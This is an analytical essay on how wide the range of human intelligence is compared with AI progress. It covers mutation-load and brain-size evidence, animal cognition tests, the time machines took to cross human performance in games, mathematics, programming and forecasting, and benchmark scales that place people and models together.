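### How harmful mutations spread people out

If people share a design, something else must explain their differences. Grace and AI Impacts suggest harmful mutations. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them because their carriers leave slightly fewer descendants. The number in the population levels off when mutations are removed as fast as they arise.

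In the simplest model, each person is born with U new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces the expected number of children by a fraction s. If the average person carries n mutations, selection removes about n × s of them per person in each generation, so the balance is at

n = U / s

People differ in how many harmful mutations they carry, with an SD of about the square root of the average number. If each person has one new mutation, and each mutation reduces the number of children by 1%, the average person carries 100, with an SD of 10. Suppose each mutation also lowers some ability by 2%. The second-best person in a thousand, with about 60 fewer mutations than the second-worst, is then 3.4 times as able. At 1% per mutation the ratio is 1.8, and at 5% it is about 22. The model can produce Wechsler's small ratios, but it doesn't solve Gwern's puzzle of why they are small, because other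 inputs produce much larger ones.

None of these inputs depends on how hard it is to design a better brain, so people would differ in ability whether that was easy or nearly impossible. AI Impacts notes that breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. However, Grace allows that AI engineers could learn something from the spread among people if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

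The model also suggests that the most able people may be far below what the human design allows. In the example with 100 mutations, the person with the fewest among eight billion would still carry more than 40.

Genetic evidence supports the idea that random damage lowers ability. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, studied variants with at most five copies in the protein-coding DNA of 76,783 people without schizophrenia in the UK Biobank, a large health study. People had lower general cognitive ability on average if they carried variants that cut a protein short or probably damage it in genes where broken copies are unusually rare. Such copies are rare because selection removes them, as the mutation model predicts.

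But rare damaging variants are only part of the genetics. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, a 2023 study, cites nearly 4,000 places in the genome where common variants have small effects on cognitive ability or on education, which is used as a proxy for it. Selection has not removed these common variants, so each can do only a little harm on average, and some may do none. An association between genetic damage and lower scores doesn't show how much of the variation in scores among people comes from that damage.

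The argument from similar brains could still hold if able people had more of something that engineers can add, not just fewer faults. AI Impacts gives two examples of evidence that would support it. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would probably be easy to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, making an AI larger might also bring big gains.

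### Is a larger brain a better one?

Engineers might add the equivalent of more brain tissue to an AI, and some forecasters use brain size to estimate how much AI gains from scale. The first premise of the argument for a small gap, that human brains are nearly the same size, is only loosely true. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean brain volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres and a standard deviation of 111 in about 20,000 participants. On a bell curve, the second-smallest and second-largest brains in a thousand would measure about 835 and 1,500 cubic centimetres, a ratio of 1.8, which is about the same as Wechsler's ratio for pulse rate.

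People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they varied which studies they included and how they analysed them, most reasonable choices gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. The first brain-scan study of healthy men reported 0.51, but later estimates were mostly much smaller. Cox and colleagues found 0.276 after correcting for age and sex.

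At these correlations, brain volume accounts for only 6% to 8% of the variation in test scores. For two people ten IQ points apart, volume would account for about 0.6 points on average. (Pietschnig and colleagues give 0.9, which is the right figure for a difference of 15 points.) Someone with an IQ of 160 would on average have a brain only about a tenth larger than normal. Most of the variation in intelligence must therefore come from something other than brain size, and two brains being the same size is only weak evidence that their owners are equally able.

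The weak correlation doesn't show that a much larger brain would bring little benefit. If all human brains were the same size, the correlation would be zero however much size mattered. By Cox and colleagues' figure, one SD of extra brain volume goes with about four IQ points, but IQ only ranks people, so those points don't measure how much more ability people have. Larger brains may also go with good health or nutrition, which could raise scores in other ways.

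Extrapolating the relation between brain size and IQ can give wrong predictions, as a comparison of men and women shows. Men's brains are about 1.41 SDs larger on average, according to research that Cox and colleagues cite. At four IQ points per SD, men should score nearly six points higher, but studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, suggests that other aspects of the brain's structure, function and connections compensate for the difference in size. Species differ in many of these aspects at once, as do AI systems.

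### Alexander's four explanations

Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*, at first found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing. But Grace's history of computer game-playing seemed to contradict it, because machines had taken decades to get from weak human play to the best human play. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander considered four ways to resolve the contradiction.

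Alexander accepted that the first explanation, harmful mutations, could account for why people differ, but not for why those differences should look large compared with the gap in ability between a mouse and an average person.

Perhaps, instead, people play chess with brains that evolved for other tasks. The brain makes complicated calculations to catch a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft, a building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds one from Minecraft blocks, and it does only a couple of operations a second. Weak chess players might be using their brains in this roundabout way, while masters, who often report seeing patterns on the board, might use much more of the brain's power. Two people with nearly equal brains could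 then differ greatly in chess ability. Alexander objected that driving relies on abilities the brain did evolve for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

The third explanation is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car might have excellent reflexes but cope badly with ice, making it an average driver overall. Alexander was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. One reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers at tasks where both have a chance, and not at tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

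The last possibility is that the human range is immense. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. It would spend most of those 45 years between the village idiot and Einstein.

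Alexander's evidence was the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees are closer to mice by subtraction but closer to humans by division, and Alexander didn't know which comparison to use. The quotient is also a doubtful guide to intelligence. *Cognition and Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, gives dolphins up to 4.5 and monkeys and apes 1.5 to 3.0, which would make some dolphins much smarter than any ape.

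Alexander also compared brain volumes. They ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He thought the largest and smallest human brains differed by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, though the first gap is 450 and the second is at least 550. The UK Biobank data fit his claim better. They imply that the second-smallest and second-largest brains in a thousand people would differ by about 665 cubic centimetres, and that the smaller would exceed a chimpanzee's by 335 to 560. But brain volume explains so little of the difference in people's scores that these comparisons are weak evidence about ability.

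To show that one species could cover such a large part of the scale, Alexander points out that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. This is true of the difference in weight, which is many tonnes for the whales, while an elephant weighs only a few. But the elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as the bacterium, and the ratio between the whales is small. The analogy therefore helps only if intelligence should be compared by differences rather than ratios, a question the encephalization quotient left open.

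Alexander's other analogy comes from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering could produce people a hundred SDs above average in intelligence. A simple model gives a similar number. In it, 4,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and each has a better and a worse version that are equally common. Someone with only the better versions would be √8,000, or 89, SDs above average. This assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the intelligence of anyone who has ever lived, which nobody has tested. Even if they do, the result measures how far intelligence could be raised, not how much existing people differ.

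If the human range is immense, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross it. But evolution got from apes to humans quickly, so a distance that large would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admits that chess engines and self-driving cars don't fit this pattern, because they took a lot of work to improve.

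### Tests that animals and people can both take

Brain measurements can't replace a task that animals and people both attempt. Psychologists have often given both of them oddity problems. In the easiest version, an animal sees three objects, two of them identical, and finds food under the odd one. Experimenters change the objects from trial to trial, so the animal has to learn the idea of oddity rather than remember which object to pick. A harder version might use five objects that differ in size and shape, where four share a colour and the odd one has a different colour.

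A participant in the online discussion of Yudkowsky's diagram quoted results from a 1960s experiment. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn an oddity task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The participant concluded that the best and worst humans are about as far apart as the worst humans and monkeys. This is right if the gaps are measured by subtraction (622 and 710 trials), but as a ratio the first gap is much larger, because the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys.

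The "worst humans" in this comparison are young children, so the gap of 622 trials includes the effect of growing up. The animal counts are also hard to interpret. They appear to come from a 1968 experiment by Strong, Drash and Hedges, which Thomas and Frost (1983) describe in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*. That experiment used the harder version of the task, and only subjects with earlier training on oddity problems reached the required 90% correct in two consecutive sessions of 30 trials. If these are the same results, the counts leave out both the earlier training and the animals that never learned the task.

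In a similar experiment by I. S. Bernstein in 1961, apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060, so the apes learned in fewer trials than the children in the other experiment. But Bernstein required 90% correct in only one session, and the procedures differed in other ways, so we can't use these counts to determine whether a young child or an ape learns faster.

An animal's score can depend as much on its eyesight as on its ability to learn. In another common test, an animal chooses between two new objects for six trials, with food always under the same one. The first choice is a guess, but an animal that has learned how the test works will be right from the second trial on. *Oddity* (Thomas, 2019) reports that a chimpanzee was right on about 95% of second trials after 150 problems, while a rat managed only 55% after 1,000, barely better than guessing. But rats see poorly and smell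 well. In *An Investigation of Oddity Concept Learning by Rats* (Bailey and Thomas, 1998), rats tested with scented ping-pong balls averaged 87% on the second trials of problems 16 to 30. These rats had to pick the odd one out of three balls, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the apparent gap between rat and chimpanzee disappeared. The rats did no better than chance on the first trial of a new problem, so they still hadn't learned the general rule.

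Even with suitable materials, the gap depends on which ability a test measures. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared about 100 chimpanzees, 100 two-year-old children and 30 orangutans. According to Live Science's *Toddlers vs. Apes*, they chose toddlers because toddlers seem comparable to apes in physical skills and have had less teaching than older children. On physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%, which gives the children about five times the apes' odds of success.

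The Woodcock-Johnson scale allows a rough comparison with adults too. The average two-year-old is 71 W points below the average 26-year-old, and the middle 95% of adults span 34 points. If a chimpanzee is level with the two-year-old, it is 54 points below the bottom of that adult range. The adult range would then be a little under two-thirds as wide as the gap below it, a much larger fraction than in Yudkowsky's drawing. But this estimate is based only on the physical problems. Including the social ones would put the chimpanzee lower, and it couldn't take most of the Woodcock-Johnson tests at all.

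Any task that animals can attempt must be simple, so most adults do it almost perfectly and look alike. On a task that separates adults well, such as calculus, every animal scores zero, and so do many people, which makes the least able people look no better than chimpanzees. Testers avoid this problem with children and adults by linking overlapping tests into a chain. The psychologist Hayes (1962) hoped that someone would eventually find a set of procedures to compare a rat with a monkey and the least able person with a genius, but none existed at the time.

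Such a chain would also need to measure the same ability in every species. Flaim and Blaisdell (2020) found inconsistent evidence that animals have anything like the general factor in human test scores. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, the psychologist Euan Macphail (1987) defended the hypothesis that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intelligence, and that apparent differences come from things like perception and motivation. If he was right, the mouse and the chimpanzee belong at the same point on Yudkowsky's line, so the distance between them can't be used to judge whether the human range is small.

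## How long did machines take to pass from weak to top human performance?

Unlike animals, computers can take most human tests, and engineers have spent seventy years improving their scores on some of them. Crossing time is how long AI takes to go from weak human performance at a skill to better than the best human. It depends on both the width of the human range and the pace of AI progress, so a long crossing time can mean either a wide range or slow progress.

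### Board games, StarCraft, poker and photographs

Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took 49 years to go from beginner to top human level, from 1957 to 2006. In 1957, the first complete chess program played at a rating of about 800, which is a beginner's level. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, while Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human at the time, had 2851. Rybka's rating also exceeds the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 as early as 1950.

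In 1997, the best-known date in computer chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Kasparov, by a single point in a six-game match. That margin is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

Chess programs' progress neither jumped nor stalled as they passed the best human players. They took decades to get there because they had about 2,000 points to gain. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the yearly Swedish list of chess programs begins in 1984 with a winner rated 1631. Programs therefore gained about 31 points a year up to 1984, 58 a year from then until 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when the best program had 3558. The later ratings come mostly from games between computers, so the points may not match human ones exactly.

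Records for other games are poorer. For English draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play to about 1956, or 1961 at the latest, and superhuman play to 1994, a gap of 33 to 38 years. Programs reached perfect play in 2007, so there was little room to improve on the best humans. For Go, Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives a gap of more than 30 years. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, but this date rests on informed guesses because early programs didn't play in tournaments.

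The end point is more certain for Go. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, and in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half.

In StarCraft, a real-time war game, machines took about 21 years to go from novice level to a high professional level. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) counts from 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs thought a program could have beaten a novice from the outset. The count ends in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0. MaNa ranked about 13th on that year's professional circuit, so AlphaStar was not necessarily better than the best humans. The 1998 date is also for the original game, while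 AlphaStar played StarCraft II.

The data on poker programs have a similar gap at the lower end. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that developers tested the programs almost only against professionals and other programs, so nobody knows when they passed a beginner. In limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a program called Loki played better than average in 1997 and another, Cepheus, was unbeatable by 2015, but those 18 years exclude the time programs took to cross the lower half of the human range.

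Image classification went much faster. In the ImageNet contest, a program may name five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and it scores if one is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its estimate of untrained performance on five people, the researchers and a few friends, whose median score was 81%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 84.7%. In 2015 another network scored 95.5%, above the 94.9% of a person who had practised on hundreds of images. By these measures the crossing took three years, but the top of the range is one person's score. Nobody has devoted a career to ImageNet, as grandmasters do to chess, so we don't know how good the best human could be. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead set the ends of the range at twice and half the human error rate, and found that the crossing took four years.

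Game-playing programs spent most of their history inside the human range and very little below it, the opposite of what we would expect if the village idiot and Einstein were almost side by side, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. Programs took roughly no time to get from a first attempt to beginner level in chess and StarCraft, about five years in draughts and at most 19 in Go. Comparing the time spent below the human range with the time spent inside it is more informative than the crossing time alone, because slow progress would lengthen both. However, a program that only knows the rules of chess plays a little like a beginner, so games leave hardly any room below the human range. Image classification fits the drawing better. LeNet, a pioneering image classifier, dates from 1998, 14 years before AlexNet, though it read handwritten digits, a far easier task.

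### Programming contests

In competitive programming, people write programs to solve puzzles within a time limit, and the website Codeforces gives them ratings like those in chess. DeepMind reported in February 2022 that AlphaCode, its system for these contests, would have finished slightly below the middle of the field.

General-purpose models took longer to get there. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a rating of 808, ahead of only 11% of contestants. OpenAI then trained models to reason at length before answering. Of these, o1-preview reached 1258, o1 reached 1673, and o3, announced that December, reached 2724, ahead of 99.8% of contestants. OpenAI's models had gained more than 1,900 points in seven months, while chess programs took 49 years to gain about 2,100, though equal gains on the two scales may not take equal effort.

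Machines reached top human performance less than a year later. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main competition for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11.

### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test made from American school mathematics competition problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best models at the time scored about 7%. Google's Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist in September 2024 with about 95% on a sample of the problems. Machines therefore went from passing the student to passing the medallist in just over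 two years, although the student was surely better at mathematics than most adults.

AI scores at the IMO itself then rose each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and that its Gemini Deep Think scored 35 in 2025, enough for gold. The 2024 systems needed two to three days, while Gemini kept to the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks in July 2026, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) adds that the olympiad's organisers graded both models' solutions.

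These two years cover only a small upper part of the human range, because a silver medallist is already one of the best young mathematicians in the world. The maximum score is 42 points, so the test cannot measure any further progress.

Open problems have no such ceiling. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In August an early version of its next model, Astra, solved ten major open problems, using computation that would have cost about $2,000 at list prices. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

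An OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on 18 October, according to OpenAI's account, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relays in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026). The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and implies that even an extreme concentration of waves lasts only a very short time. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The key to the model's proof is a newly constructed differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, which mathematicians had proved only in up to three dimensions.

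On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Alpöge chose the initial direction but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore partly the work of a very able human, whereas OpenAI's model produced the local smoothing proof itself.

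The Riemann hypothesis was solved ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes problem, much sooner than mathematicians had expected. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

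AI may have reached this level by a different route than people do. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who checked the Erdős result, credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast array of techniques. A person would have had to assume Erdős's opinion was wrong, spend serious time on the problem, translate the problem into another branch of mathematics and know that branch well. Patience and wide reading are probably not the main things that separate a weak mathematics student from a great mathematician. If machines can use them to make up for a lack of insight, the time machines take to get from the student's level to the great mathematician's doesn't measure the gap between the two people.

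### Forecasting

Metaculus, a website for predictions about world events, holds tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. It combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability for what actually happened divided by the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

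| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 |
| Winter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The first four tournaments show no improvement, but most of the gap between bots and professionals then closed within a year. The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

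The change surprised even the organisers. In February 2026, while the tournament that ended at −1.25 was already running, Metaculus (2026) projected that models would pass the professionals by mid-2027. This projection was for models with a standard prompt, which do worse than the best bots. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but took this back in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

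For the lower end of the range, *AI forecasting in 2026* cites ForecastBench, a test on which language models had passed the median member of the public by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, however, so comparing them with newer AI forecasts requires extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and reports that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Its criticism doesn't affect the Metaculus tournaments, where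 people and bots answered the same questions in the same months.

### All the crossings together

| Skill | Lower end | Upper end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | beginner, about 1956 | above the best human, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| Limit poker | above average, 1997 | unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years |
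| StarCraft | novice, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 21 years |
| Classifying images | median of five untrained people, 2012 | one trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Programming contests | near the median contestant, 2022 | above the best university team, 2025 | about 3½ years |
| School competition mathematics | one PhD student, 2022 | one olympiad gold medallist, 2024 | about 2 years |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | silver medal, 2024 | full marks, 2026 | 2 years |
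| Open problems in mathematics | a well-known 1946 conjecture, May 2026 | the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 6 months |
| Forecasting | median member of the public, by October 2025 | level with professionals, summer 2026 | roughly a year |

The six months for the open problems show how quickly AI moved from one level of difficulty to another that mathematicians thought was far higher. They don't measure how long AI took to cross the human range, because nobody had solved these problems, which places them above that range from the start.

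Every crossing that ended in 2018 or earlier, except the one in images, took at least 18 years, and every later one took less than four. Part of this difference comes from where the crossings start and end. Most of the recent ones start with people who are already good at the skill, and the one in forecasting ends at a draw. But even from a rating of 1631, a little above an average club player, chess programs took 22 years to reach the top, several times as long as any of the recent crossings.

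### Do faster crossings mean a narrower range?

Most of the twentyfold fall in crossing time between 1957 and 2026 must come from AI improving faster. If crossing time depended only on the human range, it would have stayed about the same from one decade to the next, unless people differ far less in mathematics and programming than in board games. Nothing in the other evidence suggests that they do. Putnam scores and Codeforces ratings both put the best people very far ahead of the rest.

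Investment is one reason for short crossing times, because developers now do far more work in a year than they used to. Small teams wrote the chess programs of the 1950s, while today's models come from companies that spend billions of dollars. Suppose effort doubles every year, and AI needs as much total effort to cross the human range as it needed to reach the bottom of it. If reaching the bottom took ten years, crossing the range would take only one more. The range would then seem narrow when measured in years, even though crossing it took as much effort as reaching it.

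Better hardware shortened the old crossings too. The best program on the 1984 chess list ran on a 4-megahertz processor. The program that passed human level, according to *A closer look at chess scalings*, ran at 1,200 megahertz in 2005. The newer chip also did more in each cycle, so it was more than 300 times as fast. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* plays versions of the chess program Stockfish against each other and attributes 30% to 50% of recent progress to hardware and the rest to better algorithms. If the same shares held since 1957, and algorithms had improved at the same rate on the original machines, the crossing would have taken 70 to 98 years instead of 49, with the same gap between weak and top players.

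The choice of starting date can matter even more. In 1956 the program Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic, which many adults couldn't have done. If that counts as weak human performance in mathematics, machines took about 70 years to reach top performance, the longest crossing of all, rather than the two to four years counted from Minerva. The later date seems more sensible because Logic Theorist worked only in a small part of logic. But counting chess programs from 1957 is uncontroversial, even though Deep Blue was useless outside chess.

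This difference between specialised and general systems makes the old and new times hard to compare. A chess program's designers had to start almost from nothing, and their work did little for poker or Go. A language model learns programming, mathematics and current affairs together, from text that includes the work of experts, before anyone tests it. The two years that language models took in school mathematics therefore leave out earlier years of general development. Even within programming, specialised and general systems give different starting dates, since the specialised AlphaCode achieved a near-median result more than two years before the general GPT-4o was rated 808.

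All these times also come from skills in which AI succeeded. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022) lists cases from four games and one medical task, spotting an eye disease in images. If AI hasn't yet reached top human performance in a skill, there is no crossing time to include. Stanford HAI reports that robots complete only 12% of real household tasks, though people have been building robots for more than half a century. In the same report, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The average would probably rise if we could include the eventual crossing times for such skills.

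Selection also affects the list of mathematical problems. After Astra solved its ten, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Yudkowsky thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this selection effect, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for (post quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He is right about mathematics, since nobody picked the hypothesis because it had turned out to be easy for AI. But a computer can check each attempt at a mathematical problem, so the result isn't representative of skills such as housework.

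Another difficulty is that progress may not be steady, as the forecasting scores show. Bots made no progress over the first four Metaculus tournaments, so extrapolating from those would have suggested that they would never finish crossing the human range. Your forecast would have changed completely after the next tournament, which implied that bots would be far ahead by the summer, but they weren't. When improvement comes in bursts, the time AI spends inside the human range depends largely on whether a burst arrives while it is there.

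A short crossing supports the claim that machines passed through the human range quickly in that skill and period. But the length of a crossing is poor evidence of how far apart people are unless we also know how fast AI was improving. We know this for chess, because the rating scale continues beyond the best human and AI kept improving at a similar rate past that point.

A fairer test would follow the same series of models through several skills over the same years, to control for the pace of AI progress. If the models took three times as long to get from the 10th to the 99.9th human percentile in mathematics as in programming, that would at least suggest that people differ more in mathematics, measured by what it takes to build such models. This test would require human results at the same percentiles in each skill. Among the cases here, only the Codeforces ratings come with percentiles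 across most of the range, and they cover only people who chose to enter programming contests. Most AI benchmarks give a single human average, which isn't enough to calculate how long models took to cross the human range.

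## How wide is the human range on the scales used for AI models?

Few tests have human results at many percentiles, but groups of people have taken some of the same tests as AI models. If we can put those tests on one scale, we can place both the groups and the models on it and compare the distance between two groups of people with the distance between two models.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

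The research institute Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No single benchmark would do, because weak models get almost everything wrong on a hard one and strong models get almost everything right on an easy one. The index links benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. It uses item response theory, but treats each benchmark as if it were a single question:

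expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI jointly estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark from the table of scores, without using release dates or computing power. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability rises or falls from that point. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

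Ten points therefore multiply the odds of success by 8 on ARC-AGI but only by 2.2 on WeirdML. In the Rasch model, the factor would be the same on both benchmarks.

Like IQ, Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary zero. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In June 2026 the highest score was 161, for Claude Fable 5, according to ProPakistani (2026). Epoch considers a ten-point gain equally impressive anywhere on the scale, at least in theory. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve might fit nearly as well while stretching some parts of the scale, so the order of the models is more certain than the size of the gaps between them.

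*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its scale has smaller numbers, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

### Adding people

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to this version of the scale. It collected published human scores on the benchmarks and entered each group of people as if it were another model:

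| Group | Typical members | Position | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | online crowd workers | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | people with or studying for a PhD in another subject | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | several experts' combined results | 2.97 | nearly, when the lab published |
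| Top performer | a few exceptional scorers | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The average human and the top performer are 3.98 units apart, almost four times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Half of that gap is between the domain expert and the top performer. By this measure, even people of average ability or above differ a great deal. But models took only two to three years to get from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert.

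The top performer's position is the least reliable. It is based on two scores of 90%, one from the olympiad medallist who took the MATH test and one from a top player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's score, yet Ho and colleagues put the model at only about 2.3, so most of the distance from there to the top performer's 4.53 probably comes from GeoBench. Recognising streets and landscapes is a strange measure of the top of human ability, and its influence could explain why the forecast has AI reaching that level more than two years after its first gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

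### Why average people came out above experts

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got this sensible order only after removing eight benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, from the set of 38. With those eight included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

This happened because the scale bases a benchmark's difficulty on how well AI models do on it. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. Three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, which asks where a ball will roll. Models had done poorly on both tests, so the scale counted these people's results as very difficult to achieve. The domain experts had no scores on the common-sense tests, only on technical ones where even they made mistakes. When the lab filled some of the gaps with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back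 above average people, but average people still scored higher than they should have.

More data could correct the order of the human groups, but different tasks would still be hard for people and for AI. An AI model that can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem may be unable to predict where a ball will roll, while a person who can solve that problem almost certainly can.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think we should expect such patterns. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so formulas that are about equally plausible will give the same system very different intelligence scores. They call AI a strange intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people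 would make. Like Bostrom, they warn against interpreting an AI's IQ score as if it were a person's.

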